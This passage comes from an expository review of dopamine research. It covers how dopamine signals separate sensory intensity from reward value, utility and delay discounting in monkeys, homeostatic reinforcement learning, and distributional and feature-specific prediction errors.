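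This supports the two-part account, but the meaningless tone already produced a smaller response than the others in the first 180 ms, so the early burst was somewhat selective. Rats may be able to recognise a familiar tone within that time.

In a separate test, where each further reward took more lever presses, the rats kept going longer for remifentanil than for sucrose. By that measure they valued the drug more, yet its tone did not produce a larger response in either period. Perhaps 21 neurons were too few to show the difference, or perhaps the value response is less exact when the rewards are very different.

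Rats previously exposed to opioids also had larger responses than drug-free rats to the sucrose tone and even to the meaningless one. Lehmann and colleagues measured firing, so this result does not test Schultz's idea about cocaine, which concerns how long dopamine lasts after its release.

### What "aversive" responses may really be

The two-part account could explain why air puffs and shocks excited some dopamine neurons in older studies. An unpleasant stimulus should produce a burst because it is intense and then a dip because it is bad, so whether researchers see excitation depends on which part of the response they measure. If an air puff raises a neuron's firing by 10 spikes per second for 80 ms and then lowers it by 4 spikes per second for 100 ms, the neuron fires 0.8 extra spikes and then 0.4 fewer than usual. A count over the whole period shows a net increase, and the neuron appears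 to encode air puffs as rewarding or to signal danger.

Looking only at a later period can mislead too. Fiorillo and colleagues found that a modest rise often followed a strong dip, within 700 ms of the stimulus, and they interpret this rise as a rebound. Some late increases might also reflect relief that the stimulus has ended.

Some of the stimuli in older studies may not have been very unpleasant. Researchers often took a blink as evidence that a monkey disliked an air puff. When Fiorillo and colleagues aimed air at a monkey's cheek, it blinked, but it would not give up any juice to avoid the air, even when the air was strong enough to push loose skin over its eye. The monkey gave up a measurable amount of juice only to avoid air aimed at its nostril.

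Frequent rewards can also hide dopamine neurons' negative response to unpleasant events. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, a 2016 study, reports that unpleasant events inhibited most dopamine neurons when rewards were rare. When rewards were common, such events also produced a short early excitation, which masked the value signal. Most dopamine experiments use frequent rewards to keep the animals working, so they may have missed this inhibition.

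Schultz, Stauffer and Lak (2017) conclude from such evidence, in *The phasic dopamine signal maturing*, that dopamine neurons typically respond to punishment with a decrease in activity. In their view, the neurons that seem to prefer punishment are unusually sensitive to physical impact and lie at one end of a single range, rather than forming a separate class.

Other researchers think that some dopamine neurons, or the dopamine in some parts of the brain, signal salience or threat in their own right. Schultz argues that experiments without rewards inevitably give this impression, because they leave out the value response to reward and show only the early burst. *Encoding of Aversion by Dopamine and the Nucleus Accumbens*, a 2012 review, describes other problems with the older studies: some used anaesthetised animals, researchers disagree about how to identify dopamine neurons from their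 electrical activity, and the stimuli ranged from bitter tastes to pinched tails. These problems could have hidden real threat signals as easily as they created false ones.

The best way to separate value from sensation is to change a stimulus's value without changing the stimulus. Taste makes this possible because an animal that falls ill after eating something new comes to dislike its taste. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) reports that the dopamine response to a taste changes along with its value. This is good evidence for a value signal in the recorded areas, the outer part of the ventral tegmental area (one of the two midbrain clusters) and the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. The study notes that dopamine behaves differently in the inner part of the nucleus accumbens.

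### Different mixtures in different regions

Recordings from single midbrain neurons do not show how much dopamine reaches each part of the brain. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) used a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it to measure this in seven mice. They recorded simultaneously from two regions of the striatum (the dorsal striatum and the outer nucleus accumbens), the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex.

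The mice first learned that a tone meant water. They then got water with or without the tone, the tone without water, or a puff of air with or without the tone. Bouchard and colleagues described the dopamine response in each region as a weighted sum:

dopamine response = β_R × prediction error + β_S × sensory intensity

The model performed worse when the researchers scrambled either term, so both were necessary. The weight on prediction error, β_R, was larger in the two striatal regions than in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, while the weight on sensory intensity, β_S, did not differ significantly between the four regions. The study describes the amygdala and prefrontal cortex as favouring sensory intensity, which is true relative to prediction error, but seems to be mainly because the prediction error signal is weaker there, not because the sensory signal is stronger.

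The sensory part came first by an average of 50 ms, as the two-part account predicts. The measurement is fairly rough because the protein takes about 50 ms to light up and more than ten times as long to fade.

Air puffs raised dopamine in all four regions, even in the striatum, where the prediction error was strongest. Dopamine fell in response to both air puffs and missing water in only 4 of 50 recordings. A pure prediction error should fall in both cases, because both are worse than expected. Under the weighted sum, dopamine rises after an air puff because the sensory part of the air puff outweighs the negative part.

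That explanation depends on some assumptions. Bouchard and colleagues assumed that the air puff was a stronger stimulus than a drop of water, but they did not measure its value as Fiorillo and colleagues had done. They also assigned it a strongly negative prediction error, so the two terms of the model were negatively correlated (−0.62). When they set the prediction error for all air puffs to zero, the correlation shrank to −0.30 and the differences between regions stayed much the same. This suggests that the regional differences do not depend on the assumed prediction error, but it does not show whether the extra dopamine after an air puff reflects the puff's force or its unpleasantness.

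In a second check, the mice received unexpected drops of water from 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Dopamine followed the size of the drop more consistently in the striatum than in the amygdala or prefrontal cortex. Bouchard and colleagues treat drop size as changing value while the sensory properties stay constant, but the largest drop is 33 times the size of the smallest and also feels different, which weakens the check.

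When the tone sounded and no water came, dopamine fell in the striatum but rose in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. Neither term of the model easily explains the rise, because the absence of water was not an intense stimulus and was worse than expected. The rise might reflect surprise, which the model leaves out, or dopamine left over from the tone, since the signal changes more slowly in these regions.

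Two other studies from 2026 used loud noise, which rats and mice avoid. In *Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens Signals Salience of Auditory Deviance*, Iizuka, Yamaki and colleagues (2026) played six seconds of noise to 37 rats. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose slightly, peaking at 96 ms, then fell well below its starting level, reaching its lowest point at about 600 ms. It rose again after the noise stopped. The first rise looks like detection, the fall like negative value, and the second rise like relief.

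Iizuka and colleagues also tested whether dopamine responds to broken patterns. Rats heard one sound repeatedly, with a different sound one time in ten, and the odd sound produced a larger response. To check whether rarity alone explained this, the researchers played the same sound as one of ten equally common ones. They attribute the larger response to the broken pattern. However, the difference between the odd sound and the control was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), so rarity remains a possible explanation. The larger response also seemed to be mainly a deeper fall in dopamine, which would make it part of the value response rather than the early burst.

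In *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*, Furuyama, Ono and colleagues (2026) played ten half-second bursts of noise to head-fixed mice. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens fell during the bursts, and on average it fell further when they were louder. Six of the 15 mice also showed a sharp rise at the start of the first burst that had disappeared by the second, as one would expect from a response to novelty. It is unclear whether loudness affected this rise, because the paper's results show that it did but its discussion treats the two as unrelated.

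In the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine rose with each burst and did not clearly fall. Earlier studies had found dopamine rising there during threats, and Furuyama and colleagues take their result as further evidence of a signal for negative value. Of these regions, the tail is the best candidate for a distinct threat signal. But louder noise is both more intense and more unpleasant, so the result could reflect either such a signal or an early sensory response with no value response after it.

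The regional results favour a position between the two sides. They count against the idea that dopamine carries the same signal everywhere, even if the neurons themselves differ only by degree. They also let the two-part account explain many responses to unpleasant events simply, as the sensory part of the signal becoming visible where the prediction error is weak. But they do not yet rule out a true threat signal in the tail of the striatum or the amygdala. Repeating the taste experiment in those regions could settle this, because a threat signal should grow as the animal learns to dislike the taste, while a sensory response should stay the same.

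## How the brain turns different rewards into one subjective value

The later part of the dopamine response depends on value, which experimenters infer from a monkey's choices. But one choice shows only which option the monkey preferred, and researchers need numerical values to compare with the firing of neurons.

### Measuring value by choice

The simplest method offers a choice between a fixed amount of one reward and varying amounts of another. In an example from Schultz, a monkey chose two juices equally often when offered 3.2 times as much juice B as juice A. At that indifference point the two options have the same value, so 3.2 ml of B is worth 1 ml of A. Juice A can then serve as a common currency, with the values of other rewards expressed in amounts of juice A. These values are only relative, because doubling the value of every reward would leave every choice the same.

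Prices like these make sense only if the monkey's choices are consistent. One requirement is transitivity: a monkey that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. (A later section sets out the other requirements.)

In *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014) tested this with two monkeys and six visual cues. Each cue signalled blackcurrant juice, a second juice, or an even chance of either. The amount was 0.45 ml for certain or an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6 ml. No physical measurement can rank these rewards, because they differ in both taste and risk.

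Six cues make 20 groups of three. In all 20, if a monkey chose A over B and B over C more than half the time, it also chose A over C more than half the time. A stricter test requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as each of the other two. One monkey passed this test in 15 of the 20 groups and the other in 14. The monkeys therefore ranked the cues consistently, but the strength of their preferences was less consistent.

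The researchers then measured the value of each cue by varying the amount of blackcurrant juice they offered as the alternative until the monkey had no preference between the two. Both monkeys liked blackcurrant best. One was indifferent to risk, while the other enjoyed it, so a gamble was worth more to the second monkey.

Next, the monkeys saw the cues one at a time while the researchers recorded from 77 dopamine neurons. The neurons fired more for cues that were worth more blackcurrant juice to the monkeys. Cues worth similar amounts produced indistinguishable responses, even when they stood for different juices or different risks. About two thirds of the individual neurons followed value. This is good evidence that the response combines taste, amount and risk, although the values measured in blackcurrant juice explained only 27 to 28 per cent of the variation in the responses.

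The response to the juice itself followed the same pattern. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (Schultz, 2019) describes an experiment in which a cue signaled an even chance of blackcurrant or orange juice. Dopamine neurons responded positively when the preferred blackcurrant juice arrived and negatively when the orange juice did.

### Utility curves

A price in blackcurrant juice does not show whether 1 ml of blackcurrant is worth twice as much as 0.5 ml. For that, economists use a utility function, u, which gives the subjective value of each physical amount. They can estimate it from gambles. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good. For an even chance of a low or a high amount,

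u(certainty equivalent) = ½ u(low) + ½ u(high)

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used this to draw a utility curve for each of two monkeys. They set the utility of 0.1 ml of juice at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, so an even gamble between them has a utility of 0.5. On one day, a monkey found this gamble as good as a sure 0.76 ml, so 0.76 ml also has a utility of 0.5. The certainty equivalent of an even gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml then has a utility of 0.25, and that of an even gamble between 0.76 and 1.2 ml has a utility of 0.75. Further gambles between the measured amounts give more points on the curve.

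Both curves were convex for small amounts, then roughly straight, then concave for large amounts. Where a curve is convex, each extra drop is worth more than the one before, so winning a gamble adds more utility than losing it takes away. In this range, the monkeys preferred an even chance of 0.1 or 0.4 ml to a sure 0.25 ml. Where a curve is concave, the opposite holds, and they preferred a sure 1.05 ml to an even chance of 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The curves also predicted the certainty equivalents of 12 gambles that the researchers had not used to draw them.

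The researchers used the curve to test whether dopamine neurons signal prediction errors in millilitres or in utility. They recorded from 83 neurons while monkeys received the outcomes of three 50-50 gambles. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so the positive error was the same for all three gambles in millilitres, but largest for the middle gamble in utility, because the curve is steepest there.

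| Gamble | Part of the utility curve | Error after the larger amount | Size of the dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | Convex, fairly flat | +0.15 ml | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | Straight, steep | +0.15 ml | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | Concave, fairly flat | +0.15 ml | 0.6 |

The last column gives the size of the response relative to the variability of the firing. The middle response was about twice as large as the other two, as expected if the neurons measure utility. This is stronger evidence than a match with rankings because it concerns the shape of the utility curve. But it covers only positive prediction errors. When the smaller amount came, the average response did not differ significantly between the gambles, perhaps because the firing rate can fall only slightly.

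The curve depends on how monkeys treat probabilities. Schultz reports that trained monkeys, like people, distort them, and that the distortion changes direction at a probability of about 0.37. If a monkey treats a probability of 0.5 as if it were 0.45, the sure 0.76 ml in the example has a utility of 0.45, not 0.5. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* describes a method without gambles, in which monkeys choose between two sure amounts that differ by only 0.02 to 0.06 ml. Where the utility curve is steep, they should pick the larger amount more reliably. This method avoids the problem with probabilities but assumes that the monkey's choices are equally noisy for small and large amounts.

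### Delay and effort

Delay lowers the subjective value of a reward without changing the reward itself. To measure this, experimenters let monkeys choose between a fixed amount of juice later and an adjustable amount sooner. Compared with juice after 2 seconds, the same juice lost about 25 per cent of its value when it came after 4 seconds, 50 per cent after 8 and 75 per cent after 16. The responses of 33 dopamine neurons to cues for these delays fell in almost exactly the same way. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the effect of a longer delay is indistinguishable from that of a smaller reward.

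The losses fit a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one. In the hyperbolic formula, a reward worth u now has, after a delay of T seconds, a value of

u / (1 + kT)

With k = 0.25, the losses relative to 2 seconds are 25, 50 and 70 per cent, close to the measured ones. The discount factor γ in reinforcement learning gives an exponential curve, which removes the same fraction of the value every second. An exponential curve that loses 25 per cent between 2 and 4 seconds loses 58 per cent by 8 seconds and 87 per cent by 16, more than the measured losses.

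This difference affects choices. With k = 0.25, a reward of 0.5 after 2 seconds is worth 0.33 and a reward of 0.8 after 8 seconds is worth 0.27, so the animal takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are delayed by another 10 seconds, their values are 0.125 and 0.145, and the animal should prefer the larger reward. An agent with a fixed γ never reverses its preference in this way.

The dopamine response to the juice itself is larger after longer delays. *Updating dopamine reward signals* offers two explanations. The monkey may be less sure when a delayed reward will come, or the full-sized reward may exceed a prediction reduced by the delay. The second explanation does not fit ordinary TD learning, in which the prediction grows as the reward approaches and reaches the reward's full value by the time it arrives.

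Effort also lowers value. Schultz defines net utility as the utility of the reward minus the disutility of the effort. In rats, a cue triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens when the reward required more lever presses. Other studies found no effect of effort on dopamine, but Schultz argues that they measured slower and much smaller dopamine changes, which probably do not reflect value.

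### Bidding for juice

Indifference points and utility curves average over many choices, so they cannot show whether a monkey values the same juice more on one trial than on the next. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) taught two monkeys to bid for juice and used each bid as a measure of the juice's value to the monkey on that trial.

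A picture showed the monkey how much juice was on offer. The monkey had a budget of 1.2 ml of water and used a lever to set how much of it to bid. A computer then made a random bid. If the monkey's bid was at least as high, it got the juice and gave up as much water as the computer had bid, keeping the rest. If not, it got all the water and no juice.

Because the monkey pays the computer's bid when it wins, it does best by bidding exactly what the juice is worth to it. Suppose the juice is worth 0.6 ml of water. If the monkey bids 0.9 ml and the computer bids 0.8 ml, the monkey pays 0.8 ml for something worth 0.6 ml. If the monkey bids 0.4 ml and the computer bids 0.5 ml, the monkey misses the chance to buy the juice for 0.5 ml. A bid of 0.6 ml avoids both mistakes.

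The incentive is weak, though. If the computer's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1.2 ml, a monkey that overbids by 0.3 ml loses 0.3²/(2 × 1.2) ml on average, or about 0.04 ml of water per trial. This may be one reason the monkeys trained for several years. By the time of the recordings, they bid more for larger amounts of juice. Their bids for the three amounts also rose and fell together, which suggests that the variation came partly from changes in how much they valued juice, not just from careless use of the lever. But the bids depended slightly on where the cursor started, which has nothing to do with value.

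Hill and colleagues classified 268 neurons as dopamine neurons, and 73 of these had a late response that varied with the monkey's bids. This response was stronger when the monkey was about to bid more for the same amount of juice, and similar when it made the same bid for different amounts. The early burst showed no consistent relationship with the bids. Selecting the 73 neurons because they varied with the bids exaggerates the strength of the relationship, but the researchers also found it in the full group of 268.

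These results are correlations, but Schultz describes a rat experiment that comes closer to showing that dopamine changes a reward's value. The rats pressed a lever for sucrose, and the researchers varied how many presses a given amount required. When light activated dopamine neurons as the sucrose arrived, the rats obtained more sucrose at the same requirement and kept pressing at higher ones. When the light came with the cue instead, the rats worked less for sucrose, probably because the extra dopamine raised their expectations and the sucrose then fell short of them.

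### Satiety and bundles

Schultz describes how satiety affects neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area of the brain above the eyes. After monkeys had drunk one liquid until they were sated, neurons there responded less to its smell, taste and sight, while some responses to other liquids stayed the same. Neurons in the primary taste cortex responded as before. This separates the sensory component from value, because the liquid became less valuable to the monkeys while its taste stayed the same. In mice, most dopamine neurons responded less to sounds that signalled food pellets as the day's experiment went on.

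The monkeys in the dopamine experiments showed less of this. The amount they had already drunk had no significant effect on their choices in the utility experiment, and little effect in the six-cue experiment. The sessions may have ended before the monkeys had drunk enough. If so, the utility curves describe monkeys that are still fairly thirsty, and might look different later in the day.

In the auction, the monkeys bid more water for the same juice after they had drunk more. This was probably because water lost value to them faster than juice did, since drinking is unlikely to have made juice more valuable. Bids in a common currency can therefore change because the value of the currency has changed.

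The same issue arises with bundles of two goods, such as the juice and leftover water that a monkey gets when it wins the auction. Economists describe choices between bundles by the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that a chooser can give up for a little more of the other without ending up worse off. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between 0.4 ml of juice with 0.2 ml of water and 0.3 ml of juice with 0.5 ml of water. Then 0.1 ml of juice is worth 0.3 ml of water to it.

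An indifference curve connects all the bundles that the monkey finds equally good. If the brain reduces each bundle to one value, a neuron that encodes this value should respond equally to every bundle on the same curve, and more strongly to bundles on a higher curve. Giving the monkey plenty of juice beforehand should change the slope of the curves, because the monkey would then give up less water for each extra drop of juice.

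### Where value comes from

A monkey's choices show how much it values water, but not why it values water at all. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that things are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need, or "drive". *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a reward function for reinforcement learning.

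The body has a setpoint, or ideal level, for water, glucose, temperature and so on. The drive D measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and the reward at each step is the fall in drive:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

In a simple version with water only, D is the square of the water deficit, so the value of one unit of water depends on how thirsty the animal is.

| Deficit before drinking | Drive before | Drive after one unit | Reward |
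|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When the body has no water deficit, drinking moves it away from its setpoint, so the water is a punishment. The model therefore produces satiety without a separate rule for it.

With several needs, the general formula is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of the i-th bodily variable, hᵢ* is its setpoint, and n and m are constants. If n is 2 and m is 1, the formula adds up the squared deficits, and hunger has no effect on the value of water. Keramati and Gutkin choose m above 1 and n above m, so one need reduces the value of satisfying another. For example, if n is 4 and m is 2, a unit of water is worth 3 to an animal with a water deficit of 2 and no food deficit. If the animal also has a food deficit of 3, the same unit is worth only √97 − √82, or about 0.8. This fits with evidence that hunger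 suppresses sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Food, water and warmth all contribute to the same D, so the agent receives one number at each step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The same unit of water is worth 7, 1 or −1 depending on the state of the body, so the reward function needs that state as an input as well as the water. The brain has suitable connections for this. The hormone ghrelin, which signals hunger, increases dopamine activity, while leptin and insulin, which signal stored or available energy, reduce it.

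### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

An agent that maximises reward might seem to have a different goal from a body that needs to stay near its setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with this definition of reward, the two goals are the same. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁, for example, has a coefficient of −1 in the first bracket and +γ in the second, which makes −(1 − γ) in total. D₂ gets −γ(1 − γ), and so on. Collecting the terms gives

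Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The agent cannot change D₀, its drive at the start. If γ is below 1, the only way to increase the total reward is to make the discounted sum of later drives smaller. (The proof assumes that the agent ends at its setpoint. The formula also holds for an agent that never stops, as long as its drive stays within limits.)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an animal with a deficit of 4 drinks one unit at each step. Its rewards are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and their discounted sum is 14.66. If it waits one step before it starts drinking, the sum is 13.19. The animal drinks the same amount of water in both cases, but staying thirsty for longer lowers the sum by 1.47.

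Without discounting, both sums are 16, because the total depends only on the first and last drives. An animal could nearly die of thirst and lose no total reward, as long as it recovered in the end. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals discount future rewards because discounting keeps them stable. That conclusion depends on defining reward as a fall in drive. If the reward at each step were −D instead, an agent would have a reason to keep its deficits small even without discounting.

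The exact equivalence also depends on exponential discounting, but monkeys discount roughly hyperbolically. If the weights shrink over time in any other way, every later drive still lowers the total reward, so deficits are still penalized. But the weights on the drives no longer match those on the rewards, so the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards may not minimize the discounted sum of drives.

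### What homeostatic reward explains

Hull's original theory could not explain why animals act before they have a deficit. In one experiment, rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns the same response because warming up early prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

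Hull's theory also has trouble explaining why food injected into a vein is not rewarding, although it reduces the need for food. Thirsty animals learn to peck a key that delivers water to the mouth, but not one that delivers it straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain computes reward by estimating, from the taste and feel of food or drink, what it will do for the body. The effect on the body comes later and determines when the animal stops eating or drinking. This gives the sensory component a role in calculating value, and explains why dopamine neurons can respond to juice before the body has absorbed any. It also explains the appeal of saccharin, whose taste leads the brain to expect calories that it doesn't provide.

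Taste cannot be the only source of the estimate, however. As mentioned earlier, mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to choose sugar.

Learned values pose another problem, because an animal may learn about a cue in one bodily state and meet it again in another. Keramati and Gutkin's agent can learn separate values for different internal states, but it has to experience each state first. The salt-deprived rats described earlier, however, responded to the salt cue before they had tasted salt in their new state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to cover how the body's state changes already learned values.

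The theory only partly fits the utility curves. With one need, its reward is a concave function of the amount up to the setpoint, so the agent should always avoid risk. The monkeys avoided risk with large amounts of juice but sought it with small ones. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward for very tasty food, and this bonus does not come from any bodily need. With a squared drive and a bonus of 2 per unit, an agent at its setpoint gets −1 + 2 = 1 for eating another unit, so it eats too much.

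Some rewards have no known setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not cover social rewards or novelty. Information is probably another reward without a known setpoint. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* reports that dopamine responses follow monkeys' preferences for information even when the size, probability and delay of the reward are the same.

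### Doubts about a common currency

The evidence that dopamine neurons put very different rewards on one scale is thin. Most experiments compared one juice with another, or different amounts of the same juice. Lak and colleagues also compared juice with a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut, and found that the neurons' responses matched the monkey's preferences. But *Reward Bases*, which proposes a model with several types of reward, points out that this result comes from 19 neurons in one monkey, and describes the experiment as the only known published one of its kind.

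Consistent choices show only that an animal behaves as if its brain calculated a value. Schultz accepts that habit, convention and exploration also affect choices, and writes that the field lacks a definition of value that does not depend on choice, but hopes that a neuronal signal could provide one. So far, researchers have identified such signals by how well they match choices, so the signals are not yet independent evidence. They could become so if researchers identified a value signal in simple choices and then used it to predict behaviour when habit also affects choices.

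The scale may also shift with experience. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys' utility functions adapted when they spent weeks receiving small rewards, large rewards or the full range. The utility of 0.5 ml may therefore depend on what other rewards the monkey is used to, in which case a curve measured in one setting may not apply in another. Stauffer and colleagues found more stability, as a curve measured only between 0 and 0.5 ml had the same convex shape as the lower part of the full curve. The long exposure to each range in the adaptation study might explain the difference.

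Dopamine responses also adapt to the range of rewards. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes an experiment in which the larger outcome of an even gamble produced the same response in every gamble, although the prediction errors differed tenfold. The neurons seemed to divide the prediction error by the standard deviation of the possible outcomes. For the larger outcome of an even gamble, the error and the standard deviation both equal half the difference between the two amounts, so the result is always 1. This scaling cannot explain the differences in the utility experiment, because all three gambles there had the same spread. But it means that equal dopamine responses in different settings need not indicate equal value.

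Even within one setting, different parts of the brain may value the same reward differently. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports an experiment in which tones signaled to rats that a possible reward would come after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, the dopamine response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to a tone for immediate reward, but in the dorsolateral striatum it was much smaller. A rat can act on only one preference at a time, but the dopamine signals in these two regions would give different rankings of a small early reward and a large late one.

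## Whether the brain's learning signal is a single number

In the original theory, dopamine neurons broadcast one reward prediction error to much of the brain. But different parts of the striatum have different time horizons, which does not fit this theory. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls the original theory "probably too simple". Researchers have proposed three kinds of additions, which are easy to confuse. In the table, R is the reward, V is the present prediction and V′ is the prediction one step later.

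| Claim | Examples of errors the brain would compute |
|---|---|
| Many errors about one reward | R + γ₁V₁′ − V₁ and R + γ₂V₂′ − V₂ |
| Errors about things other than reward | R + γV′ − V, and flavour received − flavour expected |
| Several separate rewards | R(food) + γV′(food) − V(food), and the same for water |

An animal could have thousands of different dopamine signals and still learn from a single reward number, R. A model of its learning would need more than R only if the animal learned from separate rewards.

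### Many errors about one reward

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons work with different predictions of the same reward, some too high and some too low. This happens if a prediction rises at one learning rate, α⁺, after positive errors and falls at another, α⁻, after negative ones. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. The prediction V stops changing, on average, when

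α⁺(1 − V) = α⁻V, so V = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

If α⁺ and α⁻ are equal, V settles at the average, 0.5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, it settles at 0.75, and if α⁻ is three times α⁺, at 0.25. A reward of 0.6 produces an error of −0.15 when V is 0.75 and +0.35 when V is 0.25. A set of such predictions describes the spread of possible rewards as well as their average. In recordings from mice, dopamine neurons did differ in the reward size at which their response changed from a decrease to an increase.

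Neurons can also differ in how far ahead their predictions reach. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* studied monkeys that searched for a rewarded target and could then choose it again for more rewards. In a simplified version, a monkey that has ruled out all the other targets is sure of a reward now and two more afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.66, the value of these rewards is 1 + 0.66 + 0.66² = 2.10, which falls to 1.66 and then to 1 as the monkey collects them. With γ = 0, the value is 1 each time. A γ of 0.66 best explained the responses of one neuron deep in the midbrain, while a γ of 0 best explained those of another nearer the top.

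Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already modelled an agent made of many small learners, each with its own γ. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward T steps away is

∫₀¹ γᵀ dγ = 1 / (1 + T)

This is the hyperbolic curve from the experiments on delay, with k = 1. So monkeys could discount hyperbolically even if each part of the brain discounts exponentially.

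Two 2025 papers in *Nature* developed these ideas. Masset and colleagues found a range of discount rates among individual dopamine neurons in mice, and Sousa and colleagues reported that the neurons together form a map of how much reward to expect and when. All of this is evidence for many prediction errors about one reward, because the predictions vary but all concern the same juice or water.

### Splitting one error by feature

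The most confusing case is a model from Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Ben Engelhard had recorded dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze, and Daw expected the ordinary theory to explain the data, but it did not. Towers appeared on the left and right of the maze, and a mouse earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. As the mouse moved through the maze, some neurons responded to towers on one side and others to the mouse's position or direction of view, but most of them responded alike when the water came.

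The model starts from a common way of estimating value. A program describes the state S by a list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as "there is a tower on the left", and gives each a weight:

V(S) = w₁φ₁(S) + w₂φ₂(S) + …

An ordinary TD error uses the whole sum. In the feature-specific model, each dopamine neuron receives information about only some of the features. In the simplest version, with one feature per neuron and N neurons, the error of neuron i is

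δᵢ = R/N + γwᵢφᵢ(S′) − wᵢφᵢ(S)

where S′ is the next state. Adding up all the δᵢ gives R + γV(S′) − V(S), the ordinary TD error.

Suppose there are two neurons, γ is 1, and the features are a light with a weight of 0.6 and a tone with a weight of 0.2. When the light comes on alone, the errors are 0.6 and 0, so only one neuron responds. If both cues are on when a reward of 1 arrives, and then go off, the errors are 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. The two neurons respond in opposite directions to an expected reward, but their errors still add up to 0.2, the reward of 1 minus the summed weights of 0.8.

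The reward remains a single number in this model. R has no subscript, and every neuron gets the same share of it. If the dopamine from all the neurons mixes before it changes any connections, the model learns exactly what ordinary TD learning would. The model is evidence against a single *error* that every neuron signals, but not against a single *reward*.

In the mouse data, neurons that responded to towers on one side responded much more strongly when that side was already ahead. This supports the model, because a tower on the side that is ahead makes a correct turn more likely and so raises the expected reward, while a tower on the other side lowers it. A simple visual response would not explain the difference. But Joshua Dudman, quoted by The Transmitter, objects that the model fits the data only qualitatively. It can also accommodate many patterns of response, because the modeller may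 choose the features.

In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) showed mice striped patterns on the left or right of a screen before giving them any reward in the task. Dopamine axons in the dorsomedial striatum already responded to patterns on the opposite side of the body, and showing each pattern 25 times did not weaken the response. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side. The feature-specific model can produce this result only if the weight on those patterns starts above zero. That weight could reflect a built-in expectation about what will matter, or the response could be the early sensory burst. Either way, the mice later learned from only one kind of reward, sugar water.

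Feature-specific errors also occur outside the dopamine system. For *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* (2019), Oemisch, Westendorff and colleagues recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of two monkeys that had to learn which of two colours currently earned juice. In 53 per cent of the neurons, the response to an error depended on a feature of the chosen stimulus. For example, a neuron might respond to surprising outcomes after the monkey chose one colour but not the other. These signals appeared about 100 ms later than general prediction errors, perhaps because the brain first registers an error and then works out which feature to attach it to. Oemisch and colleagues calculated every error from a reward of 0 or 1, so their results too concern many errors about one reward.

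### Errors about flavour

To find out whether dopamine neurons report errors about anything besides reward, researchers have to surprise an animal without giving it something better or worse than it expected. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) did this by switching the flavour of rats' drinks between grape and tropical punch. The rats drank equal amounts of both when given a choice and worked equally fast for both.

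The 30 neurons that the researchers identified as dopamine neurons responded to extra and missing drops in the usual way. They also fired more when the flavour changed in either direction. An undetected preference for one flavour could not easily explain this, because a rat that preferred grape should have shown a negative prediction error when punch replaced it.

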